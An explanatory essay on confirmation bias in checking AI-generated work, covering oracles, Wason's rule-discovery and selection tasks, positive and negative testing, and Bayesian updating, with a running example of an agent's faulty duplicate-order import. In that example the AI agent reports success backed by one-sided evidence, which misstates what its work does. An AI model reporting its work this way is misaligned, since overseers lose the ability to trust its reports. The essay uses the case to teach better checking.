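# Confirmation Bias in Checking AI-Generated Work

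## What it means to check that work is right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in people who were guessing a hidden rule, judging a stranger or arguing about a disputed question. It can also affect the checking of finished work. A programmer who thinks a repair has succeeded may carry out every step of a check and end up more confident than the check warrants. Much of the work that now needs checking comes from AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step, running commands and reading their output. Agents also do a growing share of the checking.

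Someone who says a task is "done" is making a claim, which here means a statement to be checked. The claim usually needs spelling out first, because "done" does not specify what must be true. If an assistant says a financial summary is done, the claim may be that every figure in it matches its source. Whether that is true does not depend on how hard the assistant worked or how good the summary looks. A check is any attempt to show whether the claim is true, such as running a test, reading the code, redoing a calculation or looking up a source. Reading the summary and finding it sensible checks very little unless the reader already knows the figures.

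### The duplicate orders

Suppose a shop loads its orders into a database from a file, one order to a row, and some orders appear in the file twice. The owner asks an AI agent to make the import drop duplicates, which the owner defines as rows with the same customer and order number as an earlier row. The agent edits the program, runs it and reports success. As evidence, it shows the import dropping three duplicates. By reporting success, the agent is claiming that the import now drops duplicate orders and nothing else.

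The claim is false. The new code drops every row whose customer it has seen before, whatever the order number, so it also drops a customer's second, different order. The agent didn't make up its demonstration, though. The three rows were real duplicates, and the import did drop them.

### Oracles, false passes and false alarms

Testing a system means doing something to it and observing what happens. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a research survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formalises this idea by requiring a usable test to have at least one stimulus followed by at least one observation. Someone or something must then judge whether the observed behaviour is right, and software testers call whatever does this an oracle. In the shop, the oracle is the owner's definition of a duplicate. In other cases it may be a known answer, a second method of calculation, an earlier version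 of the program or a person who knows the business.

Some oracles take almost no effort to use. If a program crashes, no one needs a specification to see that something is wrong. But much wrong work, including the faulty import, runs to the end without crashing. Where no written or automatic oracle will do, Barr and colleagues note, the last source of guidance is a person, who may know informal expectations and facts about the field that no document contains. For example, anyone who has worked in the shop knows that good customers order again.

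An oracle can be wrong. Barr and colleagues compare it with an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, which they call the ground truth and which nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. In general, no oracle is both. An oracle may also give no verdict on some behaviour, or give a probability instead, much as a reviewer may say that a change is "probably fine".

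A check can err in two ways. It can report no error in work that is wrong, which is a false pass, or report an error in work that is right, which is a false alarm. An unsound oracle produces false passes because it accepts wrong behaviour, while an oracle that rejects right behaviour produces false alarms. A false pass can also happen when the oracle judges every case it is given correctly, if nobody ran the case in which the work goes wrong.

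*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristic devices, which help with a decision but sometimes lead to the wrong one. Every stage of a check therefore leaves room for judgement, so a prior belief can influence the outcome.

### What confirmation bias is

In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological evidence, Nickerson (1998) describes the bias as "the seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs", to expectations or to a hypothesis under consideration. He stresses that the selectivity is unwitting. Unlike a defence lawyer who knowingly presents only the evidence for her client, a person with confirmation bias builds a one-sided case while believing that he is trying to find out the truth. Nickerson concedes that deliberate and unwitting selectivity are hard to tell apart in practice.

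The bias does not need a motive either. People favor conclusions they want to be true, but Nickerson finds it well documented that they are also partial when they have no stake in the answer. A programmer wants her own repair to work. A colleague who reviews it may not care either way, but still starts with the hypothesis that it works, because the message at the top of the change says so. Giving the review to someone with no stake in the result removes the motive but may not remove the bias.

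Confirmation bias can also make a reviewer too critical. Nickerson points out that someone who sets out to refute another person's hypothesis, if biased, favors his own belief that the hypothesis is false. A reviewer who is convinced that AI agents write bad code is therefore as open to confirmation bias as one who trusts them, but is liable to raise false alarms rather than pass faulty work.

A second definition, from McKenzie's handbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, limits confirmation bias to ways of testing or evaluating a hypothesis that systematically lead to too much confidence in it. The two definitions differ when someone gathers evidence in a lopsided way, knows it, and discounts the evidence accordingly. The search is still partial in Nickerson's sense, but McKenzie would not call it confirmation bias because the final confidence is about right. McKenzie holds that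 lopsided testing makes an inquiry inefficient but produces overconfidence only if the tester fails to allow for it afterwards.

McKenzie's definition is practical for checking work because it compares how sure the checker ended up with how sure the evidence allowed the checker to be. This comparison applies to AI agents as well as people. We can examine whether an agent's tests and conclusions lean toward its earlier statement that the work succeeded, without first deciding whether a language model has beliefs or wishes.

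### Three places where it can enter a check

A checker chooses tests, interprets their results and decides when to stop. Confirmation bias can affect each of these steps, and a check can fail at one step even if the other two are sound.

Checkers choose their tests before they have any evidence. Nickerson reports that people tend to look for information that would support a favoured hypothesis and not for information that would count against it. This may be partly because they don't know what to look for. In work by Deanna Kuhn that he describes, some participants could not say what evidence would be inconsistent with their own theories, and someone who can't say this can't choose a test that might produce such evidence. Other people can think of contrary evidence but don't. When David Perkins and his colleagues studied people's reasoning about a controversial issue, participants mostly gave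 reasons for their own view, but could give reasons against it when explicitly asked. A later group of researchers took this as a sign that people lacked motivation more than ability. A prompt to think of contrary cases is enough for a checker who could have thought of them anyway, but one who cannot imagine how the work might be wrong needs to learn more about the work.

Interpretation can go wrong even when everyone sees the same evidence. In a 1983 experiment that Nickerson recounts, John Darley and Paget Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test, after leading one group to believe that she came from a well-off family and the other that she came from a poor one. The first group rated her performance above her grade level and the second rated it below. The viewers had no contact with the child, so they could not have changed her behaviour. A reviewer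 who reads an agent's code after reading that it works is in a similar position, although the reviewer may also be able to run the code.

Dismissing contrary evidence can be reasonable. McKenzie asks what a person should do on hearing that the Earth is shaped like a cone, and the person should surely doubt the informant. Similarly, a programmer with good grounds to trust a piece of code may be right to suspect a failing test, because tests contain mistakes and false alarms are common enough. The sign of bias is unequal scrutiny, such as checking every failing test for mistakes but no passing ones. The programmer will then find and remove false alarms but miss the tests that pass when the code is wrong.

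A checker must also decide when the evidence is enough to stop. Neither definition lists this decision separately, but both imply it, since a check has no natural end. Nickerson cites Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg for the view that people generally need less evidence to accept a hypothesis than to reject it. Pyszczynski and Greenberg add that the difference depends on how confident people were at the outset and how much a correct conclusion matters to them. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, participants could keep testing for as long as they wished, and most announced a wrong rule once they felt sure.

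Even if a checker chooses good tests and reads each result correctly, the rule for when to stop testing can mislead him. For example, a test with some randomness might let wrong work through 20 per cent of the time. If the checker reruns the test after each failure, up to three runs in all, and stops at the first pass, wrong work gets through with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, assuming the runs are independent. The rate rises because he keeps testing after an unwelcome result but stops after a welcome one.

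A checker who looks for evidence before announcing "done" is better placed to judge the work fairly than one who looks only afterwards. Nickerson concludes from the experiments that once people have taken a position, their main purpose becomes defending it, and that they may then treat evidence unfairly even if they treated it fairly before.

### When an AI made the work

A programmer who tests her own program has always faced this problem, but AI agents make it routine. One system often writes the code, the tests and the report on both in a single session. If it misreads the request, the same misreading can go into all three, and they will then agree with one another. A reader may count the passing tests and the matching report as two pieces of support for the code, even though both come from the system that wrote the code and may share its mistake.

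The quality of the writing in an agent's report is also a weak guide to the quality of its work. People who have not understood a task often write about it badly, so experienced readers learn to treat vagueness and gaps as warnings. But language models routinely produce fluent, orderly prose, and an agent's summary of a broken import can have the same structure, confident tone and neat piece of evidence as its summary of a working one. Worse, good writing can lead readers to believe the work is right before they start checking it.

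The checker may also be an AI. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes to the company's code before they can merge. Anthropic estimates in retrospect that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. A Claude model also judges whether coding sessions succeeded, and it counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. But a user who overlooks a fault makes no correction, so the shop owner's session could count as a success unless the judging model noticed what the owner had missed.

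AI laboratories already produce a large amount of their own work this way. *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026) put the share of new code at Google that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers" at 75 per cent in April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. Anthropic's figure was more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. By September the share was above 90 per cent of contributions, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, which Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarises. These figures come from companies that sell the products involved. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution" and that Anthropic admits no third party has verified several of its internal measures. Google's phrase "approved by engineers"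 shows that engineers checked the code in some way, but not what they did before approving it.

Human attention has not grown at the same rate. According to Business Standard, the filing puts the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Even if volume greatly exaggerates the useful output, an engineer who once read every line of a colleague's change can hardly do so now. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. There are already signs of this. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes another Anthropic report, in which the company's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's instruction, decision or approval. An employee with several agents waiting has a reason to accept one agent's report and move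 on to the next.

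## Positive tests and what they cannot reveal

An engineer with several agents waiting for approval may have time for only one quick check. If an agent reports that an import now drops duplicate orders, the obvious check is to feed it a duplicate and see whether the import drops it. This is a positive test, which uses a case where the behaviour will occur if the claim is true. A negative test uses a case where the behaviour will not occur if the claim is true, such as a returning customer's new order, which the import should keep.

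Psychologists have found that people mostly run positive tests, a habit called the positive test strategy. Running positive tests is often a good way to find out that one is wrong, though many psychologists took the habit as a plain example of confirmation bias. How well positive testing works depends on what kind of mistake the work contains.

### Wason's three numbers

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment with 29 psychology undergraduates, whom Wason tested individually. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule about the relation between three numbers. The student had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three, with a reason for each, and after every set Wason said whether it conformed. He asked the students to use as few sets as they could and to announce a rule only when they felt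 "highly confident" that it was correct. If it was wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

The hidden rule was "increasing numbers". Wason picked it because almost every rule that 2, 4, 6 suggests, such as "consecutive even numbers" or "going up by two", is a special case of it. A student who believes in "going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 hears that the numbers fit the hidden rule. She would get the same answer for any of the infinitely many other triples that go up by two.

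Six students announced the right rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of 8.0 triples before announcing a rule, and the 22 had tried 3.68. Wason also counted how many of each student's triples fitted the reasons the student had written down so far, and how many clashed with one of them. The ratio of clashing to fitting triples averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triples that clashed with any of their written reasons.

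The figures show that most of the students became confident on very little evidence, all of which was bound to come out in their favour. Because the figures compare students who chose their own tests, and only six succeeded at once, they cannot show that the others would have found the rule if made to test differently.

One of the 22, a first-year student aged 19, began with 8, 10, 12 and wrote "two added each time" as her reason. She then tried 14, 16, 18 and 20, 22, 24, now with even numbers in order of size in mind, followed by 1, 3, 5. All four triples conformed, and she announced, wrongly, that one starts with any number and adds two each time. After 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, she announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two, which was also wrong. After 3, 10, 17 and 0, 3, 6, she announced that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, which is nearly the same rule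 in new words. Her next triple, 12, 8, 4, was the first that did not conform, and she wrongly concluded that one must always add the constant number and never subtract it. She then tried 1, 4, 9, which conformed, and gave the right rule after 17 minutes.

The student dropped "even numbers" after her triple 1, 3, 5 broke that rule but still conformed to the experimenter's. She never tested "two" this way before her first announcement, though 1, 4, 9 would have worked as well then as it did at the end. Wason points out that such a test takes no great insight. The student doesn't need to have an alternative rule in mind, only a triple that resembles the earlier ones but breaks the rule under test.

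Wason considered other explanations for the students' wrong announcements. They might have announced a rule just to leave, but they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. They might have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, as in the number-series puzzles of intelligence tests. That could explain one wrong announcement, and ten of the 13 students who made only one did get the rule at their next attempt, but it can't explain the nine who made two or more. They may have found it easier to ask the experimenter than to test for themselves, although Wason thought this unlikely. He adds that outside the laboratory, no authority tells people whether they are right. A programmer who releases a repair and waits for complaints is also relying on someone else to check it, but customers may take weeks to report a fault, or never notice it.

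### Five ways for a hypothesis to relate to the truth

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, explain that the students had trouble because every triple that fit their hypotheses also fit the hidden rule. They call the set of cases that fit the tester's hypothesis the hypothesised set, H, and the set of cases that have the property of interest the target set, T. In Wason's game, H might be all triples that go up by two, and T is all triples that increase. The hypothesis is correct if H and T are the same set.

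A positive test checks whether a case from H belongs to T. If it doesn't, the hypothesis covers too much. A negative test checks whether a case from outside H belongs to T. If it does, the hypothesis covers too little. Either result refutes the hypothesis, but each kind of test can produce only one of them. In the table, the hypothesis is always "going up by two", while the hidden rule varies.

| Position of H and T | Hidden rule | Can a positive test refute the hypothesis? | Can a negative test refute it? |
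|---|---|---|---|
| H lies inside T | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 conforms |
| H and T overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not conform | Yes: 4, 6, 2 conforms |
| H surrounds T | Consecutive even numbers, rising | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not conform | No |
| H and T are disjoint | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 9, 5, 1 conforms |
| H and T are identical | Going up by two | No | No |

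Wason designed his game so that most students would start with H inside T. (The two sets could not be disjoint, because 2, 4, 6 belonged to both.) If a student in that position runs only positive tests, every test passes, just as it would if her hypothesis were correct, so she cannot tell from the results whether it is.

Positive tests could have refuted the 19-year-old's later attempts. One of these, "The middle number is the mean of the other two", also covers falling triples such as 12, 8, 4, which fit H but not T. She tried only rising triples before she announced it. Positive testing would have worked if she had picked more varied triples that fit her hypothesis.

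Klayman and Ha point out that the advice to "seek disconfirmation" is ambiguous. It can mean testing cases that should lack the property if the hypothesis is true (negative tests), or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. The two coincide when the set of cases the hypothesis covers (H) lies inside the set that actually has the property (T). When H surrounds T, they conflict, and negative tests alone will never reveal the mistake.

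### Which test is more likely to fail

A tester rarely knows how H and T lie. Klayman and Ha therefore ask which kind of test has the better chance of refuting a wrong hypothesis, given things that the tester might be able to estimate. They use four quantities:

- p(t) is the share of all cases that have the property.
- p(h) is the share of all cases that should have it if the hypothesis is true.
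- z⁺ is the share of cases in H that lack the property, and so the chance that a random positive test refutes the hypothesis.
- z⁻ is the share of cases outside H that have the property, and so the chance that a random negative test refutes it.

The cases with the property consist of some inside H, which make up p(h)(1 − z⁺) of all cases, and some outside it, which make up (1 − p(h))z⁻. Together they must come to p(t). Solving for z⁺ gives

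z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ · (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If the hypothesis is about the right size, p(h) equals p(t), the first two terms cancel, and z⁺ = z⁻ · (1 − p(t))/p(t). If fewer than half of all cases have the property, z⁺ is then larger than z⁻, so a positive test is more likely than a negative test to expose the mistake.

Suppose a file has 1,000 order rows, 50 of them duplicates, and an import drops 50 rows, of which 40 are duplicates and ten are genuine orders. Both p(h) and p(t) are 0.05. The import has made ten mistakes among the 50 duplicates and ten among the 950 other rows. A random duplicate therefore survives with probability 10/50, or 20 per cent, while a random other row disappears with probability 10/950, or about 1 per cent. Each positive test, which checks a duplicate, is 19 times as likely to fail as a test of another row, matching the formula's 0.95/0.05. Checking three random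 duplicates gives the tester roughly an even chance of seeing a failure, and she would need to check more than 60 of the other rows to have the same chance.

The sizes don't have to match exactly. Positive tests have the advantage whenever p(t) ≤ p(h) ≤ 0.5, unless both are exactly 0.5. In this range, neither p(t)/p(h) nor the multiplier of z⁻ can make z⁺ smaller than z⁻. Negative tests have the advantage whenever p(t) ≥ p(h) ≥ 0.5, with the same exception. In all other cases, which test has the advantage depends on the actual error rates.

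Klayman and Ha argue that positive tests work better for most hypotheses people care about. These hypotheses concern rare things such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1 per cent of people, and nobody has much confidence in a hypothesis that obviously predicts far too many cases or far too few. Even Wason's rule, "increasing numbers", holds for only about one in six random triples. His students went wrong because their hypotheses were much too narrow, and nothing in the game revealed this. Even negative tests chosen without skill would have helped them. Four random triples from a large range of numbers would refute "going up by two" about 52 per cent of the time (1 − (5/6)⁴), and the 22 unsuccessful students had used nearly four triples each.

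When this analysis is applied to finished work, its weak point is the assumption about size. An astronomer can estimate how many stars have planets before she knows which ones, but a shop owner who accepts that the import "drops duplicates" may have no idea how many rows it drops.

The choice of test also depends on which error would do more harm, as well as on how likely the test is to fail. Klayman and Ha use the examples of a personnel director and a doctor. The director may worry more about hiring someone incompetent than about turning away someone good, and so should check the people judged competent. The doctor, facing a serious infectious disease, must worry most about missing a case, and so should check the people judged healthy. In the shop, a surviving duplicate may lead to a second parcel that the customer can send back, while a lost order may mean a lost customer. An owner who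 fears lost orders most has reason to run negative tests even if they are less likely to fail.

Test results can be unreliable. A test that depends on a slow network connection will sometimes fail on correct code, so a single failure does not prove the code wrong. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to this case and recommend the test whose chance of failing most exceeds the failure rate that even the best possible hypothesis would produce. Suppose a positive test would fail 20 per cent of the time on wrong code and 15 per cent on right code, while a negative test would fail 10 per cent of the time on wrong code and never on right code. The negative test is the better choice because the difference is 10 percentage points rather than 5.

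### The duplicate orders as two sets

Let H be the rows the import should drop by the owner's definition, and T the rows it actually drops. The claim "The import now drops duplicate orders and nothing else" means that H and T are identical.

The agent's code drops every row whose customer has appeared before. That includes every real duplicate, so the real duplicates (H) lie inside the set of rows the code drops (T), just as in Wason's game. Showing 3,000 duplicates disappearing instead of three would have been no more likely to reveal the fault.

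Suppose the 1,000 rows consist of 800 first orders from different customers, 150 further orders from returning customers, and 50 duplicates. The code drops 200 rows, 150 of them by mistake. A positive test, which checks that a duplicate is dropped, never fails. A negative test, which checks that a genuine order is kept, fails with probability 150/950, or about 16 per cent, if the order is chosen at random, so three such tests would all pass about 60 per cent of the time. Testing a new customer's first order can't reveal the error, because faulty code and correct code both keep it. A negative test fails every time if it uses a row that resembles a duplicate but isn't one, such as a second order by the same customer under a new number.

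Now suppose the code has a different fault. It compares both customer and order number, but it compares them character by character, and some order numbers in the file have a space after the last digit. The code treats a number with the space as different from the same number without it, so it keeps the duplicate. This import drops too little, so H surrounds T, and a tester could import any number of genuine orders without seeing a failure. Only a positive test can expose the fault, and it has to use a duplicate affected by the extra space. If five of the 50 duplicates are affected, a test of three chosen at random will miss the fault more than 70 per cent of the time.

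The sets partly overlap when an import has both faults, and a common mistake makes them disjoint. If every repeated order appears exactly twice and the code drops the earlier copy instead of the later one, it drops none of the rows it should and an equal number that it shouldn't. A tester who feeds in one pair will miss the fault if they only count the surviving orders, but will find it if they check which row survived.

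In the tests so far, the tester starts from a row and checks what the import does with it. Klayman and Ha also consider tests that start from the outcome, which here means taking a row the import has dropped and checking whether it was a duplicate. They call this a positive target test and count it as the other half of the positive test strategy. It finds the same mistakes as a negative test, often much faster. In the file with 150 lost orders, a tester who picks at random among the rows that should stay has about a 16 per cent chance of hitting a lost order. If she picks among the 200 rows that the import dropped, the chance is 75 per cent. The agent's evidence looked good because it had started from duplicates. If it had drawn its three examples at random from the dropped rows, the probability that all three were real duplicates would have been about 1.5 per cent.

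Target tests need a record of what the import dropped, and many programs don't keep one. Klayman and Ha describe a similar difficulty for a university admissions panel, which can see how its admitted students turn out but learns almost nothing about the people it rejected. The shop's database likewise contains only the orders that got in, so the staff will see no sign there of a dropped order, though they will eventually notice a surviving duplicate.

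Comparing counts can also help. If an import drops 200 rows from a file with 50 duplicates, the claim is false whatever the rows contain, because sets of different sizes cannot be identical. The tester needs to count the duplicates without relying on the agent's code. Equal counts prove little, since the import that lost ten orders and kept ten duplicates dropped the right number of rows.

### The four-card task

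Another of Wason's puzzles, the selection task, shows the same habit with a different kind of claim. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must decide which to turn over to test the rule that if the front shows a vowel, the back shows an even number. Only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule, so the right choice is E and 7. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) report that typically under 10 per cent of people choose this pair. Most turn over the vowel alone, or the vowel and the even number. Klayman and Ha interpret these choices as a positive test and a positive target test, a combination that works well when a hypothesis must match the truth in both directions. The card rule runs in one direction only, so a consonant with an even number does not break it. Some participants may take "if" to mean "if and only if", as people often do in conversation. Participants do much better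 when the setting makes the forbidden case obvious. Asked to enforce "if a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19", they check the beer drinkers and the people under age. The wording of a claim about the import matters in the same way. Testing "if a row is a duplicate, the import drops it" requires checking the duplicates and the rows that survived, but not the dropped rows. If the claim adds "and nothing else", the dropped rows need checking too.

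### Does positive testing show bias?

The argument from Wason's result to confirmation bias goes roughly like this. People mostly run positive tests, and a positive test cannot show a hypothesis to be false. So people avoid the evidence that would show them wrong, which makes them biased.

People mostly run positive tests. Klayman and Ha cite many replications, although people test more widely when they have plenty of tries and no pressure to decide quickly. But these tests are hard to count. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, point out that a student who believes the rule is "even numbers" may suppose for the moment that it is "odd numbers" and try 3, 5, 7. To an observer this looks like another confirming triple, but if it conforms to the actual rule, it refutes "even numbers". Comparing triples with written reasons, as Wason did, catches some of these cases,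 but counting conforming triples alone would not.

A positive test can refute a hypothesis unless every case that fits the hypothesis also fits the true rule, either because the rule is broader or because the hypothesis is correct. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) describes a 2001 experiment by Rossi and colleagues that shows this. Participants were told that 2, 4, 6 did not fit the hidden rule, which was "decreasing numbers". They guessed rules such as "ascending odd numbers" and ran positive tests, trying triples that fitted their guesses, such as 3, 5, 7. They were told that these triples did not conform. They received more than four times as much negative feedback as people given the usual task, and over half found the rule at the first attempt. Branchini and colleagues conclude that positive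 testing "cannot be condemned per se".

A preference for positive tests also does not show that people are avoiding bad news. According to *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task*, people by default find triples that conform to the first example more useful, but willingly produce ones that don't when these serve their goal. The example itself may be partly why people form over-narrow hypotheses. In *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, Gale and Ball (2005) cite a study whose participants believed that the regularities in 2, 4, 6 had come about by chance. These participants were less inclined to form such hypotheses. People who take 2, 4, 6 for a helpful example naturally assume that its even numbers and steps of two are relevant.

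Positive testing is a bias in McKenzie's sense only if it leads to too much confidence. A student who had tried four triples that go up by two could have said, without making a mistake, that the rule was "going up by two, or something wider". But the 22 students, whom Wason had asked to wait until they were highly confident, announced a narrow rule after tests that could not distinguish it from a wider one. Their mistake was more in what they concluded than in the tests they chose. The same applies to the shop owner. Trying a duplicate first is sensible, since a repair that does nothing would fail that test, but it would be a mistake to stop there and believe the words "and nothing else".

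### Two rules instead of one

Running too few negative tests is not the whole problem, because people can do better while running fewer. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues kept Wason's rule but named it DAX, and called all triples that break it MED. Participants had to discover both rules, starting from 2, 4, 6 as an example of DAX. After each triple they heard "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", which gave them the same information. Klayman and Ha report that these participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet solved the problem far more often. Gale and Ball put success at about 20 per cent in the ordinary task and commonly over 60 per cent in the version with two rules.

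Klayman and Ha's explanation is that people treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests on both. Someone who thinks DAX means "going up by two" might guess that MED means "uneven steps", and try 2, 4, 7 to confirm it. The experimenter answers "DAX". The triple was a positive test of the guess about MED, but it also served as a negative test of the guess about DAX, although the participant never had to think of it as an attempt to prove anything wrong. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version of Wason's 2–4–6 Task*, found the same pattern with a broader rule, on which 88 per cent succeeded with two names and 21 per cent without. Their participants tended to look for examples of MED, which also tested the limits of DAX.

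Gale and Ball doubt that this explanation is complete. They gave 43 students the two-rule version and let each try exactly ten triples. All the students saw 2, 4, 6 as an example of DAX, but the example of MED was 6, 4, 2 for some and 4, 4, 4 for the others. Of the 23 students given 6, 4, 2, 17 found the DAX rule. Only four of the 20 given 4, 4, 4 did, which is no better than in Wason's original task. Every student who succeeded had tried at least one descending triple. If unexpected answers of "DAX" were what helped them, they should also have tried more triples with uneven steps than the unsuccessful students, but they did not try noticeably more.

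A descending triple such as 6, 4, 2 cannot refute "going up by two" because, as Wason had already noted, it violates both that hypothesis and the true rule. It must help by drawing attention to order, so that "increasing numbers" comes to mind as a possibility. The example is also a broad hint, and some of the 74 per cent success may reflect the hint more than any change in how the students tested. Still, the four successes out of 20 suggest that two names do little good if the contrast between the examples is misleading.

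Telling people to run negative tests has had mixed results. Branchini and colleagues describe experiments in which Gorman and others asked participants to try cases they expected to be wrong. This helped in a card game and in the DAX and MED version, but not in the original task. In their own experiment, Branchini and colleagues had participants list the properties of 2, 4, 6, find the opposite of each property, and build triples from the opposites. Success nearly doubled. To separate the effect of opposites from the effect of close attention to the example, they had another group only list the properties. The participants who used opposites did not try more triples, but they returned less often to the same hypothesis and were more aware that order might matter.

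All of this comes from a number puzzle that researchers gave to students and later to language models. A shop's order file offers richer clues than three numbers, but the same exercise is easy to carry out on the import. The agent's claim is that the import drops duplicates and keeps all other orders, and the owner can ask for a demonstration of each. A new customer's first order would prove little, because even the faulty import keeps it. To find a better case, the owner can list what makes a row a duplicate (the same customer and the same order number) and change one of them at a time. If only the order number changes, the faulty import wrongly drops the row.

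## How much a passed check should raise confidence

The faulty import fails when the owner tries a returning customer's second order. An import that passes this test deserves more trust, but it may still have a fault the test doesn't cover. The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this difference between failing and passing. His argument gives testers a reason to look for failures, but it doesn't give them a way to measure how much a pass should raise their confidence. They need Bayes' rule for that, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

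### Popper's argument for seeking failures

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general claim covers more cases than anyone can examine.
2. However many cases have come out as the claim predicts, the next one may not, so passed tests never prove the claim.
3. A single case that contradicts the claim proves it false.
4. Testers should therefore look for cases that might contradict the claim.

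As Klayman and Ha put it, one conclusive failure can counter a lifetime of passes.

The first premise does not hold for every check. If the claim were about only one file of 1,000 rows, the owner could prove it by comparing every row with the database. But the owner also wants the import to work on next month's file, and no check today can cover orders that customers haven't placed yet.

Popper also preferred to test bold claims that rule out a great deal. The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), part of her book on statistical testing, that he distrusted the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler because their supporters could find confirmation wherever they looked. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) illustrates the value of bold claims with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in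 which two forecasters predict next month's weather in Turin. One predicts rain on three days, which would be true of 4,060 of the roughly one billion possible patterns of wet and dry days in a 30-day month. The other predicts rain on only the third, fourth and seventh, which would be true of one pattern. If both are right, the second forecaster deserves far more credit.

"The import handles duplicates sensibly" is a vague claim, since its author could defend many results as sensible. "The import drops duplicate orders and nothing else" is easier to refute, because a single wrongly dropped row would contradict it.

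### When the test itself is at fault

A failed test contradicts the agent's claim only if the test worked as intended. Suppose the owner puts a returning customer's new order into a file, runs the import and looks for the order in the database. The order should be there if the claim is true, the order number is new, the test runs the repaired program rather than the old one, and the search looks in the right database. If the order is missing, at least one of these conditions is false, but it may not be the claim.

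This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Duhem wrote that a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not where the mistake is.

One way to judge whether the code or the test caused a failure is to estimate how likely each is to be correct. Suppose a programmer is 90 per cent sure of the code and 95 per cent sure of the test, and suppose that wrong code or a broken test always produces a failure. She should expect a failure 14.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), and when one occurs, the chance that the code is wrong is 69 per cent (0.10 / 0.145). For a colleague who was 99 per cent sure of the code and equally sure of the test, that chance would be only 17 per cent. After the same failure, she will check the code first and he will check the test first. Mayo objects that people can adjust their starting probabilities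 to blame whichever one they want.

Mayo thinks that scientists can often do better by investigating each possible explanation separately. Her example is the discovery of prions, the infectious proteins behind kuru and mad cow disease. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contained nucleic acid, the material of genes. When Stanley Prusiner's preparations appeared to contain protein and no nucleic acid, he first thought he had made a mistake. But if he had merely overlooked some nucleic acid, boiling, ultraviolet light or another treatment that kills viruses and bacteria should have removed the infection. None of them did, while substances that destroy proteins did. A programmer can usually investigate a failed test with much less work, by reading the test file and searching the database by hand.

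A pass also depends on assumptions. If the search runs on a copy of the database that already contained the order, the test will pass whether or not the import works. So neither a pass nor a failure is fully conclusive, and a checker needs a way to measure how much each should count.

### What a pass is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the result should not change anyone's mind.

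Suppose that agents attempt the shop's repair 1,000 times and get it right half the time. Of the 500 wrong imports, 400 drop every further order from a known customer, like the one in the shop, and 100 drop nothing at all. The owner can test an import with a duplicate, which it should drop, or with a returning customer's new order, which it should keep. Suppose also that right imports fail each test 5 per cent of the time because of mishaps such as a lost connection. (To keep the numbers round, wrong imports have no mishaps.)

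| | Test with a duplicate | Test with a returning customer's new order |
|---|---|---|
| Right imports that pass, of 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Wrong imports that pass, of 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.19 | 4.75 |
| Chance that the import is right after a pass | 54% | 83% |
| Chance that the import is right after a failure | 20% | 6% |

In the test with a duplicate, 475 of the 875 imports that pass are right, or 54 per cent, so an owner who started at 50 per cent has learned very little. In the test with a new order, 475 of the 575 that pass are right, or 83 per cent. Right imports pass both tests equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often wrong imports pass.

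The same reasoning works without counting imports. Write C for "the claim is true". The probability that the claim is true and the check passes is P(C) × P(pass | C), where the second term is the probability of a pass if the claim is true. The probability that the claim is false and the check passes anyway is P(not C) × P(pass | not C). Every pass happens in one of these two ways, so the share of passes in which the claim is true is

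P(C | pass) = P(C) × P(pass | C) / [P(C) × P(pass | C) + P(not C) × P(pass | not C)]

This is Bayes' rule. For the test with a duplicate it gives 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.54. Dividing the formula by the matching one for "not C" removes the long denominator:

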